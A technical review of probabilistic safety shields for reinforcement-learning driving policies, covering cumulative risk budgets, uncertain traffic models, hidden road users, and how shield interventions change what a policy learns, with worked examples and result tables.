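*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) states that standard probabilistic shields do not keep the overall risk below the threshold. In a traffic version of the paper's example, the ego vehicle passes three side roads. At each of the first two, it can stop and look at no risk, or roll through with a 10% risk of a crash. The third carries a 10% risk whatever the vehicle does. The total risk may not exceed 20%.

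At the first side road, rolling through and then driving as safely as possible gives a risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, so the action passes. At the second, the same calculation gives 19%, so rolling through passes again. A car that rolls through both crashes with a probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, so the drive as a whole exceeds the limit even though each action passed the check.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They use a shield without memory because it is easier to compute, but it ignores accumulated risk. Risk can also build up with Pranger and Könighofer's shielding tool, which compares the risk of each action with a fixed limit, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards.

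How much this matters depends on how often a car's available actions are close to the risk limit. Bouton and colleagues' random driver made about 87 decisions per crossing in the scenario with a car and a pedestrian. If every decision had carried the maximum allowed risk, roughly 87 of the 10,000 crossings would have ended in a collision, but none did. Most allowed actions in their simulation must therefore have been far safer than the threshold required. A policy trained for speed has more incentive to choose the riskier allowed actions, but the shielded learner had no collisions either.

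### A risk budget for the whole drive

The simplest fix is a stricter threshold. If a crossing never takes more than 100 decisions, limiting each to a risk of one in a million keeps the total below one in 10,000. But this assumes the car uses its full allowance every time. In the stop-line example, even going when the road is clear carries a risk of 50 in a million, so no action would meet the threshold.

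A better repair is to keep track of the risk already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number q to every state, the highest probability of a crash still permitted from there on. It starts at the limit for the whole drive. With each action, the policy must also state what budget it wants in each possible next state, and the shield enforces two conditions:

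- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed q. A crash counts as a budget of 1.
- No new budget may be smaller than the lowest crash risk achievable from that state. Otherwise the car could end up with a budget it cannot keep.

On the road with three side roads, the car starts with q = 0.2. If it rolls through the first, it crashes with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise continues with a new budget q′, so

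0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.2,

which gives q′ ≤ 0.111. Rolling through the second side road would need a budget of 0.19, so the shield forbids it. Stopping needs only 0.1, for the unavoidable risk at the third. If the car stops at the first side road instead, it keeps the full 0.2 and may roll through the second. It can take either risk but not both, and the total stays at 19%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its action from the state and the remaining budget stays within the overall limit, both during and after training. They also prove that the shield allows the best safe policy, provided the lowest achievable risks are exact. In practice, value iteration only approximates these risks. Bouton and colleagues compute the probability of success, and their estimate rises from 0 towards the true value, so stopping early makes the shield too cautious. If crash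 risk were also calculated upwards from 0, stopping early would make the shield too lenient. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that gives an upper bound on the risk.

Their tests covered data streaming and several small games, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit in every test, though it learned much more slowly in two games where the obvious route was dangerous. The largest test, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states, which is close to the size of Bouton and colleagues' problem with one car but far below the 23 million states for a car and a pedestrian. None of these studies tested the risk budget in traffic.

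### Why the policy has to declare its plans

Without such declarations, a shield cannot be both safe and free of unnecessary interventions. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example that can be read as a traffic scene. A van arrives from the left or the right with equal probability. Pulling out in front of it always causes a crash, waiting is safe, and the overall risk of a crash may not exceed 50%. A policy that pulls out only in front of vans from the left exactly meets this limit, as does one that pulls out only in front of vans from the right, but a policy that pulls out in both cases always crashes.

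Now suppose a van comes from the left and the policy chooses to pull out. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done if the van had come from the right. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the same move for vans from the right, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. The risk budget avoids this problem because the policy must divide its 50% before the van appears, for instance by assigning a budget of 1 to a van from the left and 0 to a van from the right.

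For policies that declare nothing, Heck and colleagues build a shield that at first allows only the safest actions. A program then goes through records of earlier drives and adds one recorded choice at a time to the shield, together with the events that led up to it. After each addition, the program computes the highest risk any policy could run under the enlarged shield, and it undoes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The result depends on the order of the records, since a useless early choice can use up the allowed risk that a useful later one needs.

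They compared this with a common memoryless shield, which limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest one available. Across 36 combinations of task, policy and threshold, the memoryless shield exceeded the threshold in 12. In one task, a reward-seeking drone delivered parcels with a permitted crash risk of 20%:

| Shield | Crash risk | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
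| Memoryless | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from records | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The memoryless shield had no effect here, since the drone's risk without a shield was also 24%. The shield built from records kept the risk almost exactly at the permitted limit and blocked about a third of the actions. These tasks had known probabilities and at most 87,000 states, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work with a full traffic model.

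A designer can also check the finished policy instead of each action. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) set a required safety probability for a whole episode and a required confidence level, then run the trained policy until they can decide with that confidence whether it meets the requirement. This measures the accumulated risk directly, but it can't replace a shield because it doesn't block unsafe actions during training or on the road.

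### When the traffic model is wrong

All of these calculations depend on the model's probabilities, and Bouton and colleagues note that their result holds on real roads only if the model is conservative. Their simulated driver always yields to a pedestrian and never changes acceleration by more than 1 m/s² beyond what the rules prescribe. The model therefore assigns zero probability to a driver who fails to yield or exceeds that limit while looking at a phone.

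Engineers could estimate the probabilities from recorded traffic, but this takes a great deal of data when events are rare. Suppose they have watched 1,000 drivers approach while another car pulled out, and none accelerated. The simplest estimate of the probability that a driver accelerates is then zero, and a shield using that estimate would allow "go" at any threshold. But the 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.37%. To bring its upper end below 0.01%, as λ = 0.9999 requires, the engineers would need about 37,000 observations in which no driver accelerated.

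The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of risk budget, but assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals at every step. If the intervals contain the true values, the real risk cannot exceed the limit. The researchers choose intervals that all contain the true values at once with a set confidence, 95% in their experiments, which makes each interval wider. In a model with a million separate transitions, each transition would need about 175,000 observations instead of the 37,000 in the example. A traffic model can pool data across grid points because the same description of a driver applies at each one, but that description then has to be right.

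Tests of the shields covered data streaming, a grid game and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields that used the simplest estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce, though the policies under them earned high rewards. The robust shields earned lower rewards until more data came in, but they met the safety level throughout, except in a slippery version of Pacman, where the smallest samples left the intervals too wide for any robust shield to meet it. The measured safety levels are rough, since each comes from three training runs and 15 test episodes per trained policy, so the case for the robust shield relies more on the proof than on these measurements.

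The intervals also cannot reveal events that are missing from the data. A car might reverse out of a junction even if no recorded driver has done so. The robust shield therefore needs either a complete list of possible next events or an assumed minimum probability for each one. With such a minimum, enough observations can establish, at the chosen confidence, that no possible event is missing from the data.

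Brorholt and colleagues instead update the shield while the policy is learning. In their example, the risk of an action is estimated at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. Blocking the action produces no new data, so the estimate may never narrow. Allowing it provides that data, but at a risk that may exceed the limit, which is acceptable in a simulator and hard to justify on a street. Their method also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time, but drivers behave differently in rain, at night or in another city.

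If the designer does not trust any estimate of how likely each movement is, Pranger and Könighofer's tool can instead assume that an opponent chooses the most harmful movement the model allows. But if the model lets every approaching driver accelerate, the ego vehicle must again wait at the stop line until no car is within 53 metres.

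## Hidden cars, sensor errors and many road users

A probabilistic shield looks up how safe an action is in a known state, which includes every car's position and speed. At a corner where a building hides the crossing road, the ego vehicle has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the traffic could be in. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step, the ego vehicle receives an observation that may be wrong or incomplete and uses it to update its belief.

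Suppose there is a 50% chance that a car is near. The ego vehicle's sensor misses 10% of the cars in view, and on an empty road it gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If it reports nothing, the probability that a car is near falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%.

A second empty reading lowers the probability that a car is near to 1.2%, and a third lowers it to 0.14%. In the stop-line example, "go" was safe with a probability of 0.995 if a car was near and 0.99995 if the road was clear. Averaging these two figures, weighted by how likely each case is, gives a safety probability for "go" of about 0.9995 after one empty reading, 0.99989 after two and 0.99994 after three. With λ = 0.9999, the shield allows "go" only after the third. This calculation assumes that sensor errors are independent, but rain that hides a dark car from the sensor will usually still be falling a tenth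 of a second later, so the next reading may miss the car too.

When a building blocks the view, a sensor is equally likely to return an empty reading whether or not a car is behind it, so looking again does not change the belief about whether one is there. Earlier sightings can help. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests emergency braking in the CARLA simulator in two cases. In one, the pedestrian is briefly visible before disappearing behind a parked vehicle. In the other, the pedestrian stays hidden until stepping into the road, so the car can rely only on an assumption about how often people appear there.

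### Five networks and an absent car

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, built a shield for a T-junction with hidden traffic. They used value iteration and a risk threshold, as in the group's other study of intersections, but computed the full table of about 23 million states instead of splitting the problem into two smaller ones. With the full table, the shield can account for the other car stopping for the pedestrian, which may give the ego vehicle a chance to go.

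The table needs exact positions, so five recurrent neural networks estimate them from current and earlier observations. Each network outputs the likely positions of the car and the pedestrian, and the probability that each is present. The researchers trained the networks on different parts of a set of 3,000 simulated drives, so their estimates differ. Together, the five estimates form the belief. In one example, the estimated probability of a car behind an obstacle rises the longer the ego vehicle waits, because new cars keep entering the simulated road. When a car comes into view, the five estimates converge.

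Bouton and colleagues value an action by averaging its Q-values over the belief. This approximation assumes that the car will know the true state at the next step, so it overestimates how well the car can do. Averaging the safety probabilities in the same way makes them too high as well. The error matters when the right response depends on what is hidden. For example, a car halfway into the junction might need to brake if a hidden car is close, but accelerate if it is further away.

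For busier scenes, the program splits the traffic into every possible pair of one car and one pedestrian and looks up each pair in the table. It also adds an "absent" car and an "absent" pedestrian, which stand for road users who might appear. Three visible cars and two visible pedestrians therefore make 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The safety of an action is the lowest value the table gives it for any of these pairs.

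Taking the minimum ignores combined risk. If five cars each pose an independent risk of 0.01%, the minimum gives a safety of 0.9999, but the chance of avoiding all five is about 0.9995. The method can also be too cautious. A car about to stop for a pedestrian is also paired with the absent pedestrian, for whom it has no reason to stop, and the minimum may come from that pair. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be too cautious in crowds and suggest considering more road users jointly, which would require a larger table.

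They tested the policies in five scenarios, with 10,000 simulations. The ego vehicle always started from a standstill at the junction.

| Scenario | Other traffic | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One car going straight | Noisy |
| Occlusion | One car, at first behind an obstacle | Noisy |
| Car and pedestrian | The car yields to the pedestrian | Perfect |
| Two cars | The other car yields if the ego vehicle sets off | Perfect |
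| Busy junction | A stream of cars and pedestrians, with obstacles | Noisy |

The noisy sensors had typical errors of 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s and, as in the example above, missed cars and raised false alarms at rates of 10%. No policy that used the shield had a collision in any scenario. A deep Q-network without the shield had more collisions than the rule-based driver in the noise scenario, even though both used the five networks. The networks reduced the rule-based driver's collisions when there was noise or an obstacle.

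All the policies took about the same time to cross when there were only one or two other road users. Learning saved time only at the busy junction, the most complex scene, where the shielded learner was roughly twice as fast as the rule-based driver.

The networks trained on data from the same simulator used in the tests, with cars appearing at the same rate. That rate could be quite different on a real street. Bouton and colleagues also assume that the car can always match a new sighting to the correct earlier one. A real tracker might mistake a second car coming out from behind an obstacle for the first.

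Computing time limits the method too. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars, choosing an action took longer than the 0.1 seconds available. Bouton and colleagues suggest deciding every half second instead, or checking the pairs in parallel.

More traffic makes an unshielded controller more dangerous. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports that a learned intersection controller had collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. A safety filter prevented all of them, though it sometimes intervened when no crash would have followed.

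### An assumed car at the edge of view

A distance rule does not average over probabilities, so it needs a definite assumption about what is hidden. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have the ego vehicle assume that every hidden position contains a car, but that these cars keep to a speed limit. Without the limit, a distant hidden car could always be approaching fast enough to make pulling out dangerous, and the ego vehicle could never enter the road. In return, the ego vehicle must keep to such limits wherever others cannot see it.

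They also allow the car to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly enter the road. But a child may still run out. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is mainly meant to exclude responsibility, not to show that no unreasonable risk remains.

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, extend set-based prediction to hidden cars. Their program finds where the edge of the visible area crosses a lane and places a virtual car at each crossing, ignoring lanes that lead away from the ego vehicle's route or don't have right of way. It then computes every position each virtual car could reach from any starting speed up to a maximum, such as 110% of the legal limit.

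*Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler test. The test assumes that a car is travelling at the speed limit from the nearest hidden point of each crossing lane. The ego vehicle counts as safe if it can either stop before the crossing lane or clear it before the assumed car arrives.

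This test determines how fast the ego vehicle may approach. Suppose it is 5 metres long and the crossing lane is 4 metres wide. The ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds and must stop at least half a metre short of the lane. From a distance x, its speed v must satisfy

0.3·v + v²/8 ≤ x − 0.5.

To drive on instead, the ego vehicle has to cover x + 9 metres. If it accelerates from speed v at 2 m/s², this takes t seconds, where v·t + t² = x + 9. An assumed car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) must arrive at least half a second after that, so the ego vehicle needs to see at least 14 × (t + 0.5) metres of the crossing road.

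| Distance to the crossing lane | Highest speed that allows a stop | View needed to drive on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7.6 m/s | 35 m |
| 6 m | 5.5 m/s | 35 m |
| 3 m | 3.4 m/s | 37 m |
| 1 m, already stopped | 0 m/s | 51 m |

If the ego vehicle can see 40 metres of the crossing road from 6 metres away, it may continue at 5.5 m/s (20 km/h). If it can see only 30 metres, it has to slow down and look again from closer up. After stopping, it needs a view of 51 metres, because crossing from a standstill takes longer. If the assumed car could be 20% over the limit, the rolling ego vehicle would need to see 42 metres, so it would have to brake with a 40-metre view.

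Human drivers approach blind corners in much the same way. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) describes a driver who slowed until most of the intersection was visible and then accelerated. Until then, the driver could always have stopped at the line by braking at 2 m/s².

In the worked example, a car with a sensor range of 40 metres could never set off from a standstill. Kamran and colleagues found the same problem in CARLA. Their rule-based driver, which moved only when the worst-case test allowed it, failed at that range because it found no safe action except stopping. A deep Q-network succeeded, but the test was only part of its reward, so it could accept some risk to go faster.

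### Sensor errors in the worst case

*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) turns the stop-or-leave test into a shield. Besides the hidden car, the shield assumes that every visible car on a crossing lane is accelerating, and is closer and faster than measured by three standard deviations of the sensor error. It also assumes that the car ahead in the ego vehicle's lane brakes to a stop. It simulates traffic under these assumptions up to the next decision, 0.3 seconds later, and allows an action only if the ego vehicle could then still stop or leave in time. Only the nearest car in each lane matters, so the computation grows with the number of lanes, not the number of cars.

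None of the policies had a collision in training or in 30 benchmark scenarios. But the simulated sensor errors never exceeded three standard deviations, so they stayed within the shield's margin. Real sensors can make larger errors or miss a car.

The shield still allowed fast driving. A rule-based driver that always chose the fastest permitted action averaged about 7.7 seconds to cross. A deep Q-network trained with a penalty for interventions took 20 to 21 seconds under the same shield, so most of its delay came from the policy. Another learned policy, which estimated the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, took 9 to 10 seconds at its fastest settings.

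### A shield based on a map of the car's path

Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, divide the road ahead of the ego vehicle into equal sections. For each section, the program computes how soon another road user will reach and leave it. It also records whether the section begins or ends an intersection and who has priority. This representation has the same form on any street map, so a policy can drive on roads it has not trained on.

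The shield replaces the agent's action with braking at up to 7 m/s² when another road user has priority and the ego vehicle's stopping distance is almost as long as the distance to the point where their paths cross. For hidden traffic, it assumes that a car is standing at the start of the nearest partly concealed section and could accelerate as hard as possible. This is much less cautious than assuming a car at the speed limit, because in 2.5 seconds a car accelerating from a standstill at 3 m/s² covers 9 metres, while a car travelling at 14 m/s covers 35 metres.

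Haritz and colleagues tested the shield in their own simulator, on random street networks with 30 to 120 cars and as many pedestrians. They compared two shielded deep Q-networks with four rule-based drivers. One network was trained on large random maps and the other on a small fixed map. Two of the rule-based drivers used time to collision without the shield, and one of these also crept forward at blind intersections. The other two used the shield. One followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and the other accelerated to 50 km/h and left all braking to the shield.

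The study reports collisions divided by average speed. Multiplying by the speed, apparently in km/h, gives approximate counts for the 1,000 test episodes:

| Driver | Shield | Average speed | Approximate collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | No | 24.2 | 121 |
| Time to collision with creeping | No | 21.0 | 51 |
| Accelerate to 50 km/h | Yes | 23.0 | 3 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Yes | 23.0 | 2 |
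| Learned, large maps | Yes | 19.8 | 2 |
| Learned, small map | Yes | 20.1 | 1 |

Haritz and colleagues write that other vehicles caused the remaining collisions of their learned policies. They also report that the policy from the small map had a collision rate 42.5% lower than that of the shielded Intelligent Driver Model, but this appears to be a difference of about one crash. The drop from 121 or 51 collisions to three is far more convincing, especially since the driver with three never braked on its own. The shield, together with its representation of the road, must have provided most of the safety. The learned policies drove more slowly than the other shielded drivers but accelerated more gently.

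The results depend on information that a real car would have to estimate. Haritz and colleagues point out that the representation requires correct predictions of where other road users will turn, as well as their speeds and distances.

### Slowing down before the view opens

Later work tries to avoid both late emergency braking and endless waiting. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, simulated pedestrians stepping out from behind a parked truck in CARLA. They ran many simulations in advance to estimate the probability Ψ of a safe passage for each position p and speed v of the ego vehicle. When Ψ falls below the required level 1 − ε, their method corrects the acceleration u as little as possible so that

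(dΨ/dv)·u + (dΨ/dp)·v ≥ −α·(Ψ − (1 − ε)),

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which safety changes, so the car has to choose an acceleration that makes the trip safer again. This can mean slowing down well before the truck or, beyond a certain point, speeding up to get past it. In principle, the condition could also correct a learned policy, but the controller in these tests was an ordinary cruise control.

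| Start | Method | Safe trials | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away, 2 m/s | Probability condition | 98% | 26.9 s |
| | Brake at any hidden risk | 100% | 55.5 s |
| 120 m away, 6 m/s | Probability condition | 98% | 23.5 s |
| | Brake at any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s | Probability condition | 100% | 11.2 s |
| | Brake at any hidden risk | 98% | 22.6 s |

The new method was clearly faster, but each percentage comes from only 50 trials, so 98% means one collision. The required safety was only 90% or 95%. A 90% requirement would allow a collision in one of every ten passages, a thousand times the risk that λ = 0.9999 is meant to allow.

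The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) assumes that visible cars keep their speed, but every 0.2 seconds it checks that full braking would still avoid anything that might emerge from a hidden area. The version that takes hidden areas into account slows down early enough that the safety filter does not have to intervene. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) generates plausible but dangerous scenarios with hidden road users and trains a model to predict where and when the risk is high, so that a planner can avoid those areas.

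Learned risk estimates are imperfect even when nothing is hidden. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate the danger of each action at an intersection in highway-env and uses it to correct the policy's steering and acceleration. The collision rate averaged 1.6%, compared with 12.6% to 25.9% for four other learning methods, but the car still crashed in 2.8% of left turns.

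## What the policy learns when a shield overrules it

A shield that replaces actions during training also changes the experience the policy learns from. In the highway scene, the policy proposes "left", which has an estimated value of 92. Only "slower" passes the check under the RSS distances, so the car slows down instead. In the next half second, it earns 0.9 points for distance and reaches a state whose best permitted action has a value of 86. The learning target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 86, or about 86. The designer has to choose whether to assign this target to the action the policy proposed or the one the car carried out.

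### Four ways to record one decision

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues distinguish four options. The table applies them to the highway scene, with a 10-point penalty for an overruled proposal.

| What the program stores | Target for "left" | Target for "slower" | What the policy ends up proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 86 | None | Any action, since all are worth about 86 |
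| Proposed action with penalty | 76 | None | "Slower" |
| Executed action | None | 86 | "Left", still valued at 92 |
| Both, with a penalty on the proposal | 76 | 86 | "Slower" |

Crediting the reward to the proposed action is correct if the car will always have its shield, because proposing "left" in this scene makes the car slow down. Q-learning can then treat the shield as part of the environment and needs no other change. However, the value of 86 for "left" measures the result of slowing down, not of changing lanes. If someone switches the shield off, "left" is still tied with "slower", so the car may pull out 15 metres in front of faster traffic.

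Crediting the executed action gives an accurate value for slowing down but no information about "left", so the policy keeps proposing the lane change and the shield has to block it every time. The untested value of 92 also inflates the values of earlier states unless the learning target excludes forbidden actions.

A penalty for being overruled encourages the policy to propose the safe action itself. It can also make the car overly cautious, as it did in the junction study by Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues.

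Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated drone that had to hover despite random disturbances, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the shield substituted a random safe action or the closest one. Storing the executed action helped only with the closest-action shield and lowered the reward with the random-action shield. One likely reason is that some algorithms assume their own policy chose the actions they learn from, which is false when the shield chose them. Hovering a drone has little in common with changing lanes, so the ranking may not hold in traffic.

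### When many proposals lead to the same correction

When steering is continuous, a shield can turn different unsafe proposals into the same action. Suppose any steering value up to 0.3 is safe, and the shield moves larger values to the nearest safe one. Proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.3 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 0.5 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

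The usual remedy is to penalize the policy in proportion to the correction. At 10 points per unit of steering, the proposal of 0.5 loses 2 points and the proposal of 0.9 loses 6, which pushes the policy back towards the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, some on real drones, in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones or none.

They also compare two ways to model the shield mathematically. The first treats it as part of the environment. The second makes it the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm computes how a change in the proposal affects the corrected action. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs. Aliasing does more harm in the second, because if the shield corrects steering proposals of both 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.3, the computed effect of changing the proposal is exactly zero.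 With a suitable penalty, though, the second design matched or beat the first in a range of tasks.

### Training with the shield on

The obvious argument for shielding during training is that it keeps the car from crashing while it learns. In *Towards safe reinforcement learning-based traffic control via safety-layer action correction*, Liu and Mihaylova (2026) report no violations of their safety constraints during training in SUMO and rewards competitive with those of a penalty-based learner.

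A shield can also speed up learning. A crash ends the episode, so a car that keeps crashing at the first obstacle learns little about the road beyond it. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, Pranger and Könighofer found that shielded agents reached high rewards early and with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but fell into the lava throughout training.

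*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) measured both benefits in CARLA. The car had to follow a curved road with pedestrians standing still at random places. A policy set the throttle and steering, and a filter corrected the steering when the car came too close to a pedestrian. The minimum distance ranged from 4 metres when the car was pointing away from the pedestrian to 7.7 metres when it was heading straight at them. The filter is proven safe for a simplified model of how a car steers.

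The collision rate fell only from 80% to 47% during training without the filter. With the filter, the car had three collisions in all of training. Ferlez and colleagues attribute these to differences between their simplified model and CARLA's simulated car. They give the length of training as 6,000 episodes in some places and 60,000 in others. The filtered policy also collected 28% more reward than the unfiltered one, and its total was about the same as that of a policy trained on an empty road.

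The filter protected the car only from the hazards it was designed to detect. Steering away from pedestrians took the car towards the edge of the road. At the end of training, the filtered policy still hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the unfiltered policy.

### What happens when the shield comes off

Ferlez and colleagues then tested their trained policies with and without the filter, in 200 drives per combination. They repeated the tests with the pedestrians shifted at random, typically by a metre or two. The table gives the share of drives in which the car hit a pedestrian.

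| Training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter off, pedestrians shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no filter | 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 0% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 0% | 44% | 60% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with it hit pedestrians about five times as often as the policy trained without it (44% versus 8.5%). The reward included a term for staying away from obstacles but no penalty when the filter corrected the steering, so the policy gained little by steering safely on its own. The difference is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the test drives. However, each figure comes from a single trained policy, and another training run could have given a different result.

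Krasowski, Wang and Althoff saw the same pattern in recorded highway traffic, where networks trained with a shield and tested without it crashed far more often than networks trained without one.

A policy can also come to rely on a shield that remains active. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) tested lane keeping in the racing simulator TORCS. One of their comparison methods used a shield computed in advance and credited the reward to the action the agent proposed, even when the shield overrode it. The car stayed on the road, but the agent often let momentum carry it very close to the right edge. Politowicz et al. suspected that the agent was using the shield "as a crutch".

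Politowicz and colleagues' own method forbids steering towards the edge once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road. It substitutes the same amount of steering in the opposite direction and credits the executed action. This agent learned the task in 40 episodes and drove better than the comparison agent. But besides following different credit rules, the two agents had different shields, and the comparison agent had only five steering values while the other steered continuously. Politowicz and colleagues did not test either agent without its shield, so reliance on the shield remains a plausible explanation for what they saw.

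### Storing a blocked action as a crash

A learner can get some experience of danger without being in danger. For a master's thesis at Delft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zoon (2021) built two shields around a Double DQN in CARLA. In the main test, the policy drove in a single lane with about ten other vehicles and chose among 11 levels of braking and throttle every 1.5 seconds.

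One shield predicted the ego vehicle's position and speed after the proposed action, assumed that the car ahead would stop instantly, and required enough room to brake and still leave a 10-metre gap. The other compared the proposed action with that of a very cautious Intelligent Driver Model. At 10 m/s, the policy could not accelerate harder than this model when the gap was under about 16 metres. Beyond about 42 metres the shield allowed any action, and between these distances the limit loosened as the gap grew.

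With both shields, the program stored the executed action in the usual way. When a shield overruled a proposal, the program also stored an invented experience in which the proposed action earned −1, the same as a collision, and ended the episode. In the highway scene, the equivalent would be a target of −10 for "left" alongside the target of 86 for "slower".

Zoon also tried changing the training error instead of the stored experience. The new error added a term for the forbidden actions,

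w · Σ exp(β·Qᵢ) / Σ exp(β·Qⱼ),

where the upper sum covers only the forbidden actions, the lower sum covers all of them, and w and β are constants. The fraction is close to 1 when a forbidden action has by far the highest value and close to 0 when the permitted ones do. Training therefore pushes the values of forbidden actions below those of the permitted ones, without any invented rewards.

The results below are for the braking-distance shield and for a network without a shield. Each row is the average over five trained policies, each tested on 100 drives.

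| Training | Shield in the test | Collisions per km | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Off | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 5.5 m/s |
| Shield, executed action only | On | 0 | 6.5 m/s |
| Shield, executed action only | Off | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 m/s |
| Shield, blocked action stored as a crash | Off | 0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Shield, changed training error | Off | 0 | 7.0 m/s |

As expected from the highway example, when only the executed action was stored, the shield was still overruling about one action in three by the end of training, and the policies crashed without it. Collisions without the shield averaged 1.1, with a larger spread of 1.8, so one or two bad policies may account for most of them.

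Both ways of learning from blocked actions produced policies that drove without a shield and did not crash. They also had fewer collisions than the network that learned from real crashes. Zoon suggests this is because a shield blocks actions more often than an unshielded car crashes, which gives the learner more examples of danger. The changed error seems slightly better on speed, but one of its training runs broke down numerically and had to be replaced.

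Each drive lasted at most 30 seconds, so each row covers no more than about 100 km, and a rate of one collision every 30 km could easily have gone unnoticed. The task was also simple, because the policy did not steer and mainly had to learn to brake when the gap was short.

In a harder setting, penalties did not stop agents from depending on the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that played a version of the game Snake against an enemy snake. Some lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. After 270,000 training episodes, all the agents did about equally well with a shield. Without one, the agent that had trained without a shield beat all the others, including those that had been penalised, possibly because the shield penalised moves that might lead to a collision later, so the agents never learned to recognise the move that causes one.

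### A learning update for replaced actions

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds the shield's replacement of actions into the Bellman equation. It trains a task policy to earn rewards and, at the same time, a backup policy to keep the probability of ever breaking the safety rule as low as possible. The shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's proposed action and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk exceeds the limit for the current step, the backup policy acts instead. The limits for all steps add up to no more than the limit for the whole run, so the agent cannot use the same risk allowance repeatedly, which a fixed threshold would allow.

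The task policy's values follow a modified rule:

If the shield permits action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the average of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over actions a′ in the next state s′. If the shield does not permit a, Q(s, a) is 0.

After an intervention, the program updates the values of both the rejected action and its replacement. In the highway scene, it would move "left" towards 0 and "slower" towards 86. This method requires rewards that are never negative, so 0 is the lowest value any action can have and a rejected action cannot outrank a permitted one. The rewards in highway-env meet this requirement, but the example's truck reward would have to be changed first because it gives −10 for a collision.

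The change matters most when the shield is still learning. Early in training, the shield may wrongly allow a dangerous action that earns a high reward, so the task policy learns to propose it. Once the shield improves and starts blocking that action, an older method, Recovery RL, credits the proposed action with whatever happens after the intervention. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that the policy can then get stuck proposing the dangerous action, whereas giving it a value of 0 removes the incentive to do so. They prove that the values converge to those of the best policy the shield permits when the number of states is manageable and the risk estimates become accurate.

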